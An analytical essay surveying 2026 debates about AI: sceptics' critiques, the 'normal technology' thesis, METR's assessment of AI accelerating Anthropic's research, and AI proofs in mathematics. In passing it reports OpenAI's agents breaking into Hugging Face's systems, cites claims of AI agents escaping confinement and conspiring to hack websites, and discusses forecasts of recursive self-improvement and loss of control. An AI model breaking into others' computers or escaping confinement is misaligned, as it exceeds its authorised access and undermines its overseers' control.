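If AI companies became profitable, that would answer much of Zitron's complaint but not Bender and Hanna's, since a company could profit by paying data workers badly and replacing a helpline with a chatbot. McNamee is the most hopeful of the four about the technology itself. He says he doesn't doubt AI's long-term opportunity and believes it may one day be transformative, but he thinks present systems fall far short and that their financing could damage the whole economy. Bender and Hanna reject the idea that there is a single thing called AI that could transform anything. Their remedies include union bargaining, demands for openness about training data and refusing to use systems that have not been shown to be trustworthy.

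They share McNamee's view of existential risk. In *The AI Con* they treat predictions of paradise and of doom as the same error, because both present AI as a force that acts by itself and so hide the people who choose to build and buy it. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI as a threat to humanity, they and a guest criticized it in detail in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole* (2026). Richard Seymour argues in Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) that such warnings also serve a commercial purpose by attracting investment.

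Seymour's argument explains why such warnings have not hurt business, but it can't show that they are false, because a company may profit from saying something true. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers, and many other researchers who issue similar warnings have no AI company to promote. Some of McNamee's own evidence also weakens his headline. He lists recent hacks among the industry's offences, including one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He treats the hacks as negligence, which they may well be, but AI systems breaking into other organisations' computers is also an early, small example of what people who worry about losing control of AI expect. Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026), published in the left-wing magazine *The Nation*, reached the opposite conclusion to McNamee, arguing that recent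 reports of AI's destructive power were a reason to be afraid and to regulate aggressively. Both men want the companies held responsible, so they could support the same law on hacking despite disagreeing about extinction.

### After the mathematics results

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open mathematical problems. Two weeks later Zitron published his essay on household wealth and the stock market. In *Don't Drink the BAAJA Blast* (2026), an episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 dated 16 November, Bender and Hanna took the American election results as a rejection of data centres and of AI's promoters. They complained that leading Democrats were responding by moving closer to the technology industry and to "AI safety" campaigners, whom they called grifters. Bender and Hanna recorded the episode four days before the announcement that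 Anthropic's models had proved the Riemann hypothesis.

Other sceptics responded directly to the mathematics. In *Brief remark on OpenAI's giant math drop*, Gary Marcus (2026), a cognitive scientist who has criticised language models for years, objected that OpenAI had disclosed almost nothing about its method. He thought the system could be a real step towards general intelligence, or its success could depend on the fact that computers can check answers in mathematics. In 1979 the computer scientists DeMillo and Lipton, with a colleague, had argued that a proof becomes knowledge through a social process in which mathematicians read it, criticise it and build on it. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) called OpenAI's release "industrial pollution" because it demanded far more human attention than mathematicians have to give.

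DeMillo and Lipton's objection would stand even if every proof were correct. Critics who used to claim that language models only imitate reasoning have retreated considerably if they now rely on it, but DeMillo and Lipton have held this view for nearly fifty years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson partly agrees with them. He expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas for themselves, which he thinks will take years. But he titled his post of 20 November 2026 *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* as a joke about the claim that models only imitate reasoning, and some readers took it seriously and scolded him for insulting the models.

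### The parts that depend on AI being incapable

Later results have weakened the octopus argument most. In an appendix to their 2020 paper, Bender and Koller asked GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, to complete the phrase "Three plus five equals". It failed, and they argued that the problem was beyond any pure language model. Language models now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for over a century. Bender could reply that these are no longer pure language models, since their makers also train them on feedback about whether their answers succeed and connect them to other software. That reply is a fair defence of the 2020 paper, which was about learning from text alone, but it doesn't justify using the parrot image to predict what today's products will fail to do.

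The claim about meaning may still be right. A person can accept the proof and deny that the system understood it, just as nobody thinks a pocket calculator understands addition. But buyers rarely need a system to understand in this sense. They need correct results, and they can be misled only if they assume a chatbot's answer is correct because it is fluent. People often assume this, so Bender and Hanna's warning against trusting good prose remains useful even where their account of how these systems work no longer predicts what they can't do.

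McNamee's objection that the errors are unfixable is also too broad, because in some fields a program can reject wrong answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system proves a theorem correctly in one attempt out of ten, and that a program rejects every wrong attempt. After 30 independent attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%, and the user never has to look at the failures. Mathematicians can use Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. By 20 November, according to Aaronson, nobody had needed to retract an AI result that came with a complete Lean check, while several without one had failed. Lean can't tell whether the formal statement matches the question that mathematicians meant to ask. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) noted four days after OpenAI's release that nobody had yet confirmed this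 for its results. The volunteers who maintain Lean's mathematical library have verified that the Riemann proof is correct, according to *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Zvi, 2026). No such program exists for a letter to a patient or a job reference, so McNamee's point still holds there, and somebody must find the errors or live with them.

Some versions of the financial argument depend on AI's capabilities, although the argument looks independent of them. In February 2026, American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* framed the question well, as whether language models create enough value to justify trillions in investment rather than whether they create any. It predicted failure partly because it expected no significant improvement in their problem-solving soon. The autumn's mathematical results count against that expectation. But a proof of the Riemann hypothesis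 brings in little revenue, so the results don't show that the investments will pay off.

### The parts about labour and ownership

The hidden-labour argument combines a claim about wages with a claim about automation. A Kenyan worker who earned $2 an hour was badly paid, however good the resulting model is. The claim about automation, that people secretly do much of the machine's work, was true of some products but can become less true, for instance when Lean checks a proof that a person would otherwise have to check. A buyer can test this claim by asking how many people review the output.

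The argument about bargaining power gets stronger as AI becomes more capable. Staff may discover that an employer who threatens to replace them with a bad chatbot is bluffing, but the threat is real if the chatbot can do the job. This weakens Scherer's position that the true risk to millions of American jobs comes from the bubble, not automation. West (2026) made a stronger argument when she testified before the US Senate Banking Committee in June. She said that concentration in a few corporate laboratories endangers the economy whether or not the bubble bursts, and that the public could face higher prices and lost jobs, especially if everything goes as the industry intends.

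However, AI's benefits can be real no matter who gains from them. A chatbot that answers legal questions may reduce a lawyer's income and also help a tenant who could never have afforded one. Bender and Hanna object that cheap substitutes give governments an excuse to stop paying for human help, so that poor people get the machine while rich people keep the professional. Whether the tenant is better off depends on what the chatbot replaced. Even a mediocre answer may be an improvement if the tenant had no other help, but the tenant may be worse off if the city closed a free legal clinic because the chatbot existed.

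## The view that AI is useful but oversold and slow to spread

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor share many of Bender and Hanna's complaints about marketing but expect far more from the technology. They think AI could matter as much as electricity did, that companies sell some of it dishonestly, and that the largest gains will take decades because people and institutions change slowly. "We're not AI skeptics," Narayanan told machine learning researchers in Seoul in July 2026, in a talk called *What will be left for us to work on?*

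### Why some predictions cannot work

Their book *AI Snake Oil* (2024, with a second edition in 2025) grew out of Narayanan's 2019 lecture. They distinguish products that work badly now from products that can't work at all. They put most generative AI in the first group, describing it as unreliable and easy to misuse but improving fast. They often put predictive AI in the second. In *Prospect*, Ethan Zuckerman illustrated the difference by saying that AI writes persuasive text well but will probably remain bad at predicting rare, surprising events such as revolutions.

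The reason is that people's lives depend on future events that no software can learn from past records. A lender's program can learn from millions of past loans, but a particular borrower may fail to repay because of a later illness or job loss. Narayanan and Kapoor add that there may not be enough people on Earth for a program to learn every pattern that shapes a life, so collecting more data may not help much. Their main evidence is the contest to predict how children would fare, which Narayanan had described in the lecture.

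Even an accurate forecast can lead to a bad decision. In the 1990s researchers trained programs on hospital records to predict which pneumonia patients would die, and one program rated patients with asthma as lower risk. Those patients had died less often in the records because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the forecast to send them home, some of them would have died.

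This part of their work still holds, because better models don't remove the problem. Even a system that could prove the Riemann hypothesis couldn't reliably predict who will lose a job next year. But the distinction between generative and predictive AI depends more on how people use a system than on how it works. An employer who asks a chatbot to rank job applicants is using generative AI to make a prediction, and should expect the same problem.

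The claim that such products "cannot work" is also too strong for some buyers. A bank that makes thousands of loans can profit from a forecast only slightly better than guesswork, because its errors average out over many loans. They don't average out for an applicant it wrongly refuses, so a product that works for the bank can still fail that applicant.

### From a model to its effects

In April 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University. They count even major technologies such as electricity and the internet as "normal". They call AI a general-purpose technology like these, one that spreads widely, keeps improving and prompts further inventions. They offer the phrase "normal technology" as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription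 for how to treat it. They argue against the idea, common to utopians and pessimists, that AI is something like a new species that may outgrow human control.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe the *AI Snake Oil* project as calling out dubious and harmful products already in use, and their later work, including the essay, as looking ahead. In September 2025 they renamed their newsletter from *AI Snake Oil* to *AI as Normal Technology*. They are turning the essay into a book for 2027.

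Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a new capability changes society only after several slower steps. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss work they admire, gives an example from law. Building a better language model is invention, using it to make a legal research tool is innovation, and persuading law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor split diffusion into early use by individuals and the reorganisation of firms, laws and customs. In slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan gives each stage its own measure: tests of the model for invention, trials of products with professionals for innovation, surveys for early use and economic statistics for reorganisation.

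Narayanan lists herding, in which researchers crowd into one approach and neglect others, as one of the limits on invention. AI has also already learned much of what it can from the internet. New knowledge about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, and Narayanan and Kapoor think societies will not and should not let AI developers run those as fast as they like. Mathematics needs no such experiments, so this year's proofs fit their account.

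Products are held back by what Narayanan and Kapoor call the capability-reliability gap, the difference between what a system can do and what it does dependably. An agent that gets each step of a task right 95% of the time will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰), if its errors are independent and nobody corrects them. Developers can close the gap by letting a system learn from real use, but this is slow where mistakes can do serious harm, which is one reason driverless cars took two decades. Much of what firms know is also unwritten, so a system may have to learn it separately at each firm. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore gave little weight to the report that GPT-4 had scored in the top 10% on the American bar exam, since lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions.

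Early use depends on people changing their habits. One survey found that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but Narayanan and Kapoor point out that they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The same study estimated the gain in labour productivity at 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That implies a rise in output of about a quarter while people were using the tools, so the total gain was small mainly because they seldom used them. These figures are more than two years old. Pew found in 2026 that about a quarter of American adults use chatbots every day, which suggests that use has grown, though Pew counted people and not hours. In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026), historian of technology Lee Vinsel still described the pattern as "the most normal way imaginable", even boring.

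Reorganising work around a new technology takes longest. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they redesigned their factories, decades after the first power stations. Law firms that bill by the hour may have to change how they charge before a faster tool is worth buying, and courts may have to decide who is responsible for its mistakes. Faster drafting also doesn't necessarily help the public. If both sides in a lawsuit file twice as many documents, neither gains an advantage and the judge has more to read. Narayanan and Kapoor see this kind of arms race in both law and scientific research.

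Their evidence is less persuasive for decisions about individuals. They examined about 50 uses of software that predicts people's behaviour, in areas such as crime, insurance and child welfare. Most relied on statistical methods that are decades old, and none used the newest kind. They attribute the lag mainly to safety, because complicated models are harder to check. But *AI Snake Oil* suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the newer methods predict hardly any better. If so, an agency that keeps its old formula may be making a sensible choice rather than being slow to adopt new methods.

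### The 2026 chart

In November 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor founded the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab, a non-profit research group, with Rishi Bommasani. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) explains the lab's outlook with a chart. The vertical axis shows how seriously people take AI's potential to transform society, and the horizontal axis shows how seriously they take the bottlenecks between AI and its effects.

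The top left is for people who expect superintelligence to remove the bottlenecks. Kapoor and colleagues put many AI chief executives there, and link to Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* as an example. They also include some of the industry's strongest critics, because these critics try to keep society safe mainly by slowing improvements in AI. By that description, the people who signed the 2023 pause letter would belong there too.

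People at the bottom right treat existing professions, organisations and rules as fixed and insist that AI fit around them. Examples are resistance to driverless cars, which Kapoor and colleagues regard as safer than human drivers, and bans on legal advice from AI. Bender and Hanna fit best here, since they doubt that AI will transform anything and recommend union bargaining and refusal. Zitron is closer to the bottom left, since he attributes the products' small effect to their weakness rather than to bottlenecks.

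Kapoor and colleagues place themselves at the top right, with people who take both the technology and the obstacles seriously. In their medical example, an optimist says that superintelligence will soon cure nearly every disease, and a doubter answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the doubter about trials but also want to ask how to make testing faster, for example by replacing some of it with computer simulation.

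Amodei asks much the same question, and his essay lists many obstacles, so the chart is a little unfair to him. He disagrees with Kapoor and colleagues about how quickly the obstacles will be overcome. The chart also does not show who gains. Bender and Hanna could accept everything in its top right corner and still object that the reformed institutions will serve employers.

### Objections to the word "normal"

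Audrey Watters, who writes about education technology, thinks the word "normal" is a political claim. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk given on 23 November 2026, Watters argued that the word presents AI as the next step in a march of progress that nobody may refuse. Watters drew on the historian David Noble, who traced factory automation in post-war America to corporate and military interests and thought that engineers tend to serve those in power in order to practise their profession. Watters also asked what had changed between calling AI "snake oil" and calling it "normal". In Watters's view, AI still doesn't work as advertised, so perhaps people have merely grown used to the deception.

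Narayanan and Kapoor have a good answer to the charge that they treat AI's course as inevitable. They reject the idea that technology determines its own path, and they emphasise the stages between a model and its effects partly because people can make choices at each one. They can also call some AI products snake oil and AI in general a normal technology without contradiction, just as fake medicines don't discredit medicine.

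Watters's criticism applies better to the November chart than to the 2025 essay. Narayanan's slides advise governments to promote diffusion, and Kapoor and colleagues write that preserving the status quo for its own sake stands in the way of progress. A teacher who keeps AI out of the classroom because pupils learn by struggling with their own sentences would look like an obstacle on the chart, even though the teacher may be right.

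Another complaint is that "normal" is too mild a word for what Narayanan and Kapoor now expect. *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, cites an interview in which Narayanan seemed to describe AI systems to which chief executives could hand most of their big decisions. *AI Links, 7/18/2026* (Kling, 2026) quotes him as saying that AI would do any task people could specify precisely, leaving people the work that nobody has yet defined. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor had admitted that "AI as Technology" would ideally have been a better title, but they wanted one that challenged the talk of superintelligence. The title drew attention, but it also led many readers to think that the two expected little from AI.

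Derek Thompson accepts their account of the economy but not of the danger. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026), he asked whether AI is normal. He has argued that its risks are not normal, because new abilities can surprise even the developers. He thinks this justifies extraordinary government action, including limits on what companies may release.

Kapoor and Narayanan concede in their reply that slow adoption doesn't protect anyone from misuse, since a criminal can use a new model without waiting for an organisation to reorganise. They argue that governments should strengthen the defences of possible targets, because rivals can copy a leading model within months and AI has no scarce ingredient, comparable to enriched uranium, that inspectors could control. Someone who expects AI to raise incomes slowly can therefore still fear that it will cause harm quickly.

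### Whether agents remove the bottlenecks

AI agents pose the harder challenge to the view that AI will spread slowly. Much of the delay in the later stages is time spent on work such as building products, connecting them to a firm's records and checking the results. Agents might do a good part of this work, so better AI could shorten the steps that are supposed to slow its spread.

In *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) examine the occupation that has adopted AI agents fastest. They divide software work into deciding what to build, writing it, and delivering a product that someone is accountable for. A study of 100,000 developers found that agents increased the lines of code written eightfold but the number of releases by only 30%. Under Amdahl's law, this gap would be expected if writing code had taken about 26% of developers' time, and studies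 put the share anywhere from 9% to 61%. The comparison is rough because an agent may write more lines than a person would for the same feature.

They think people will keep doing the deciding and delivering even if agents improve. Once AI can make a decision well, every competitor can use it for that decision, so firms compete on harder ones. For delivery, they rely on laws and professional norms that hold people responsible. They also recommend such rules, so this part of their prediction depends on others following their recommendation. If a firm let agents release software that nobody had read, and customers and courts tolerated it, the bottleneck would disappear. Where a program can verify the result, as Lean does for proofs, the need for human checking also shrinks without any change in the law.

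### What would count against the thesis

By their own account, a brilliant new model would not count against their view, because they predict slow effects even if capabilities advance rapidly. In the 2025 guide, they warned that readers who had come round to their view after GPT-5's disappointing launch might have misunderstood it. They say that many readers find the thesis almost tautological. Since it fits both good and bad models, it has to be tested some other way.

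*Grounded Scaling* (2026), a paper on AI agents, predicts that agents will improve abruptly once their surroundings let them check their own work reliably, because each verified success then helps to produce the next. Steady improvement would instead favour Narayanan and Kapoor's view. A jump would count against their view only at the product stage, since offices could still reorganise slowly.

Economic data offer a more direct test of the claim that change takes decades. The claim would be wrong if output per hour rose sharply within a few years in law, medicine and government, where rules and habits are strongest. It would also be in doubt if new firms built around agents displaced established ones before the older firms had time to adapt. Thompson noted in May 2026 that American growth was still average and unemployment was below 5%. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, but so would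 somebody who thinks the upheaval will start in 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a narrower prediction, without a date, that AI will not clearly beat trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events such as elections. Their 2025 guide contrasts forecasting with chess, where heavy computation gives a machine a decisive advantage. They think trained teams with fairly simple software can already forecast almost as well as the available data allow. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of imminent superintelligence, had objected that evolution never selected people for forecasting, so nobody should assume people are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that human ability depends more on tools and training than on biology, and that AI will improve people's forecasts too. Their prediction would be wrong if AI systems regularly beat such teams by a wide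 margin.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. In 2025 they thought that even this would not lead to superintelligence, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI itself. In July 2026 Narayanan said that the framework holds "unless and until" something like self-improvement breaks the pattern, and that he took the possibility seriously but was not very worried about it. Their new group is testing whether agents can do open-ended AI research that can't be scored automatically. In the first tests, expert reviewers firmly rejected the agents' papers. The group plans to repeat the tests regularly as models improve, and an accepted paper would be the kind of early warning it is looking for.

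## The view that AI is underestimated

A growing number of people think that disbelief in AI is now a bigger mistake than hype. They accept that companies exaggerate, but they say most people still picture AI as much weaker than it is. Some, like Shumer, sell AI, but others do not. In October 2026 the mathematician Masoud Kamgarpour told ABC News in Australia that he had thought AI was all hype and had been wrong. A month earlier, 42 fellows and foreign members of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, signed an open letter asking its president to declare an AI "emergency" (Luckhurst (2026), in *Is AI an existential threat to mathematics?*). Hugo Duminil-Copin, who won the Fields Medal, a top prize in mathematics, wrote in August that the best models were far better than he was at many mathematical tasks (Duminil-Copin (2026), in *Care for a little more AI?*).

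Kamgarpour's change of mind is stronger evidence than an enthusiast's opinion, because he had to give up his earlier view. But mathematicians see AI at its best, since a computer can often check a proof. A nurse or a teacher may have less reason to be surprised.

### Aaronson and the moving test

Scott Aaronson, who made the joke about parrots proving the Riemann hypothesis, made this case most forcefully. He is a professor at the University of Texas at Austin and worked on safety at OpenAI for two years, so he is not a complete outsider.

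In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), Aaronson recalled that twenty years ago sceptical computer scientists, himself included, said AI could not take over the world without warning. People would first see AI agents escape from confinement, conspire to hack websites and solve Millennium Prize problems, famous mathematical questions that each carry a $1 million reward, and that would be the time to panic. By mid-September 2026 Aaronson thought these things had happened, and he described his position as the sceptical one of 2006, updated for the news.

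Aaronson accuses many sceptics of a "shell game" in which, when AI does something they had called impossible, they say nobody ever doubted it and name another feat that would change their minds. To counter this, he suggests a thought experiment: send the news of the past few weeks back twenty years. He thinks his younger self would have taken it for the start of a "Singularity", a period of runaway technological change.

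This is a strong argument against anyone who named a test and then dropped it. But people sometimes have good reason to change a test. Many once thought that a machine would need general intelligence to beat the world chess champion. IBM's Deep Blue beat him in 1997 and could only play chess, so they were right to conclude that chess had been a poor test. It is harder to dismiss a test for that reason now, because the same family of models can write software, answer letters and prove theorems.

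Aaronson's list was also a list of danger signs. If every item on it has come true, that shows AI is powerful, but not whether it does people good.

### How fast the scores have risen

METR measures a system's "time horizon", the length of the tasks, in human working time, that it completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5's was a little over two hours. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, forecast that the best system would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March METR had put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) wrote that her forecast already felt much too conservative. She did not take the 12-hour estimate literally, because METR had few tasks that long, and the plausible range was 5.3 to 66 hours.

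The time horizon can also mislead because tenfold increases are not all equally hard to achieve. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Raising the time horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours. This makes some earlier progress look less impressive, but not the recent gains, because they came on longer tasks, where human time is a better guide to difficulty.

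Scores on one exam show how quickly AI has improved. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI published *Humanity's Last Exam* in January 2025. It has about 2,500 questions written by specialists, including one about how many tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. The best score at first was 8%. Twenty-two months later, in November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2.

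Some of that rise comes from how the test was built and run. Its makers threw out questions that the leading models of the time could answer, so the first scores were low by design. Fable 5.2 had tools, while the early models had to answer from memory. And FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 29% of the chemistry and biology answers conflicted with published evidence, so a perfect score would be suspicious. None of this comes close to explaining the whole increase. The makers wrote in 2025 that a high score would show expert-level performance on closed questions, but would not by itself show that a system could do research independently.

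### Old claims and old models

People who think AI is underestimated often point to claims about its limits that became outdated. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel gives the example of mathematics in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). In 2023 people said that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 that they could barely solve any problems in a high school competition. In 2025 models reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in 2026 they began to settle questions that had been open for decades.

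A list like this leaves out predictions that overestimated AI, such as Hinton's forecast about radiologists. People who say that AI will never do a well-defined task have a bad record, and so do people who give a date by which it will replace a profession.

Sceptics also go wrong by relying on old evidence. A researcher who runs a trial of an AI tool needs time to recruit people, watch them work and publish, and by then a better model is usually on sale. The companies have still stronger models that they have not released. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that public models alone could suggest a single jump followed by the usual pace, but that results from Anthropic's internal models make this story untenable. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement.)

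He may be right, but outsiders can't test those internal models, so they can reasonably want more evidence than the company's own scores. Predicting that the next model will fix a problem is no better an argument than pointing out that the last model couldn't, so the only way to settle the matter is to repeat the trial.

One reader who used AI constantly at work told Patel that he saw nothing like the change Patel described. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel largely conceded the point about office work. His large claim is about AI research, and he thinks it is wrong to expect GPT-6 to automate all office jobs. He has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack basic learning abilities.

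### AI that speeds up AI research

Patel thinks AI research suits present systems better than mathematics does. Mathematicians want to understand a result as well as prove it. The philosopher Toby Ord has pointed out that there is little evidence yet that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields. An AI laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, which it can test by experiment. Patel argues that a system that tries thousands of recipes and borrows ideas from neighbouring fields could therefore do a great deal without any deep insight.

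The companies report that this is already happening. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers went from using about $1,000 worth of AI agents a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August. Anthropic reported that Claude "led" over 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures measure how much the companies use AI, not how much it helps them. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers now ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Code is a poor measure of progress, because releases can lag far behind it, as they did in the study of 100,000 developers.

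METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's model development. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace. They were confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI (Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

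Readers have to take much of this on trust. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) lists what METR saw but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. METR took no payment for the work, though one member of the team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic.

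The findings that Anthropic did let METR publish are less certain than the headline. The main estimate is that scores on an index of tests are rising 1.9 times as fast as before, but it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the data, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that its models may be less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models are. If the earlier scores were too low, the real acceleration is smaller.

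Anthropic's public statements leaned towards understating the figure. In August the company wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version it was less sure, and called it plausible that the true figure was above two (Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). Anthropic had a reason to report a figure below two, because its safety policy treats a doubling caused by AI as a threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but said those models might already have crossed the policy's early-warning threshold.

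Doubling overall progress probably takes much more than doubling the speed of the researchers. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, though she did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from more computing power and from better methods. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each adds two points a year. To double the total from four to eight while computing power still adds two, better methods must add six, three times as many as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. Cotra assumes labour and experiments matter equally, so the rate of discovery rises with the square root of labour, and tripling it takes nine times the labour. Her full range for the increase in labour is four to nine times, which she raises to perhaps ten because researchers use up the easy ideas faster.

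Anthropic's staff informally estimate that AI speeds up their work about 12 times. That is close to Cotra's estimate, but both numbers are uncertain. People are poor judges of how much faster a tool makes them, and Cotra's estimate would change a lot if experiments mattered more than she assumes.

The best evidence against Patel's argument also comes from METR. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), covers tasks that call for judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI systems, its staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, though they kept improving quickly on tasks that a computer can check (Newsroom America, *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks*, 2026). Kapoor said he was not surprised. If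 choosing what to try next is a large part of AI research, AI could speed up everything else and progress would still be limited by how fast people make those choices.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

Patel thinks AI could catch up with the best AI researchers within months, and expects it to match the best human experts in every field by 2030. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), he interviewed Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind who expects slower progress. Erdil thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040.

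They disagree mostly about a feedback loop in which AI finds better ways to use a fixed supply of chips, which produces better AI, which finds still better ways. Some researchers expect the loop to continue until it has produced perhaps ten years of progress in six months. Erdil thinks there is too little evidence for this and gives it a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027* and joined the same conversation, puts the chance above 50%.

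Erdil expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on the online store Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, so he is not a sceptic by ordinary standards. He works for a company that sells AI, while Kokotajlo works for a non-profit, so readers who judge forecasts by who profits from them would have expected each to hold the other's position.

### What higher scores leave open

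Almost all of this evidence is about what AI can do. A score of 74.2% on a difficult exam doesn't show that AI has made a hospital or a school better off, and even METR's finding about Anthropic is about how fast test scores rise. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept all these figures and still expect the benefits to take decades.

Revenue is partial evidence that AI is underestimated. Todd calculates in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the revenue of the leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. He argues that prices probably understate the products' value because competition from free models keeps prices down. Revenue growth on that scale is hard to explain if the products are useless. But firms also buy things because their competitors do, and revenue doesn't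 measure harm to people who never bought the products.

Duminil-Copin accepts that AI is capable but questions its benefit in parts of mathematics. He expects AI to help with problems that have urgent uses, and thinks it would be absurd to deny this. But he asks whether mathematicians need, or should welcome, a flood of machine-made proofs in the rest of the subject.

Many people who hold this view also expect AI's harms to be larger. Aaronson wrote that he no longer knows what to tell his graduate students about their careers, and that he worries about what future his children can have. Mowshowitz thinks that if self-improvement comes as quickly as METR's result suggests, it will probably go badly and is likely to kill everyone. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a few years unless governments or companies slow it down substantially. Erdil thinks it is too early to pause,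 but he agrees with Kokotajlo that the world needs a sensible plan for AI and does not have one.

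## Mathematics and software: do test results carry over to real work?

AI has improved fastest in mathematics and software, largely because a computer can check a proof or test a program. In reinforcement learning, developers have a model try a problem many times, use these checks to find the attempts that worked, and adjust the model towards them. Newsroom America reported in November 2026 that this method is harder to apply where success is vague or slow to appear, such as when a scientist chooses a new research direction.

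A high score in either field therefore shows real skill at passing the check. The value of that skill depends on how much of the job the check covers, which is nearly all of it for proving a theorem but much less for a programmer's work.

### Answers that already existed

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice-president at OpenAI, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős and had made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website listing those problems, called the post a dramatic misrepresentation, and Weil deleted it. Bloom's site marked a problem as open if he did not know of a solution. GPT-5 had searched the published literature and found solutions that he had missed.

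The search was useful, because an old result may be in an obscure journal or use terms that nobody would now look for. But Weil had announced its results as if they were new mathematics. A checker like Lean would not have caught the mistake, since the proofs were correct, and only somebody who knew the literature could point out that they were old.

### The results of 2026

OpenAI's claim about another Erdős problem, in May 2026, held up. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Points in a row, one unit apart, give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives nearly 2*n*. Erdős found arrangements in which the number of pairs grows slightly faster than any fixed multiple of *n*. He conjectured that none does much better, meaning that for any number ε above zero, the count stays below *n* to the power 1 + ε once *n* is large enough. An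 internal OpenAI model disproved this, so for some fixed ε there are arbitrarily large arrangements that exceed the limit.

The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. Futurism quoted OpenAI's claim that AI had for the first time "autonomously solved a prominent open problem central to a field of mathematics". Unlike Weil's post, this claim came with a new argument that others could check.

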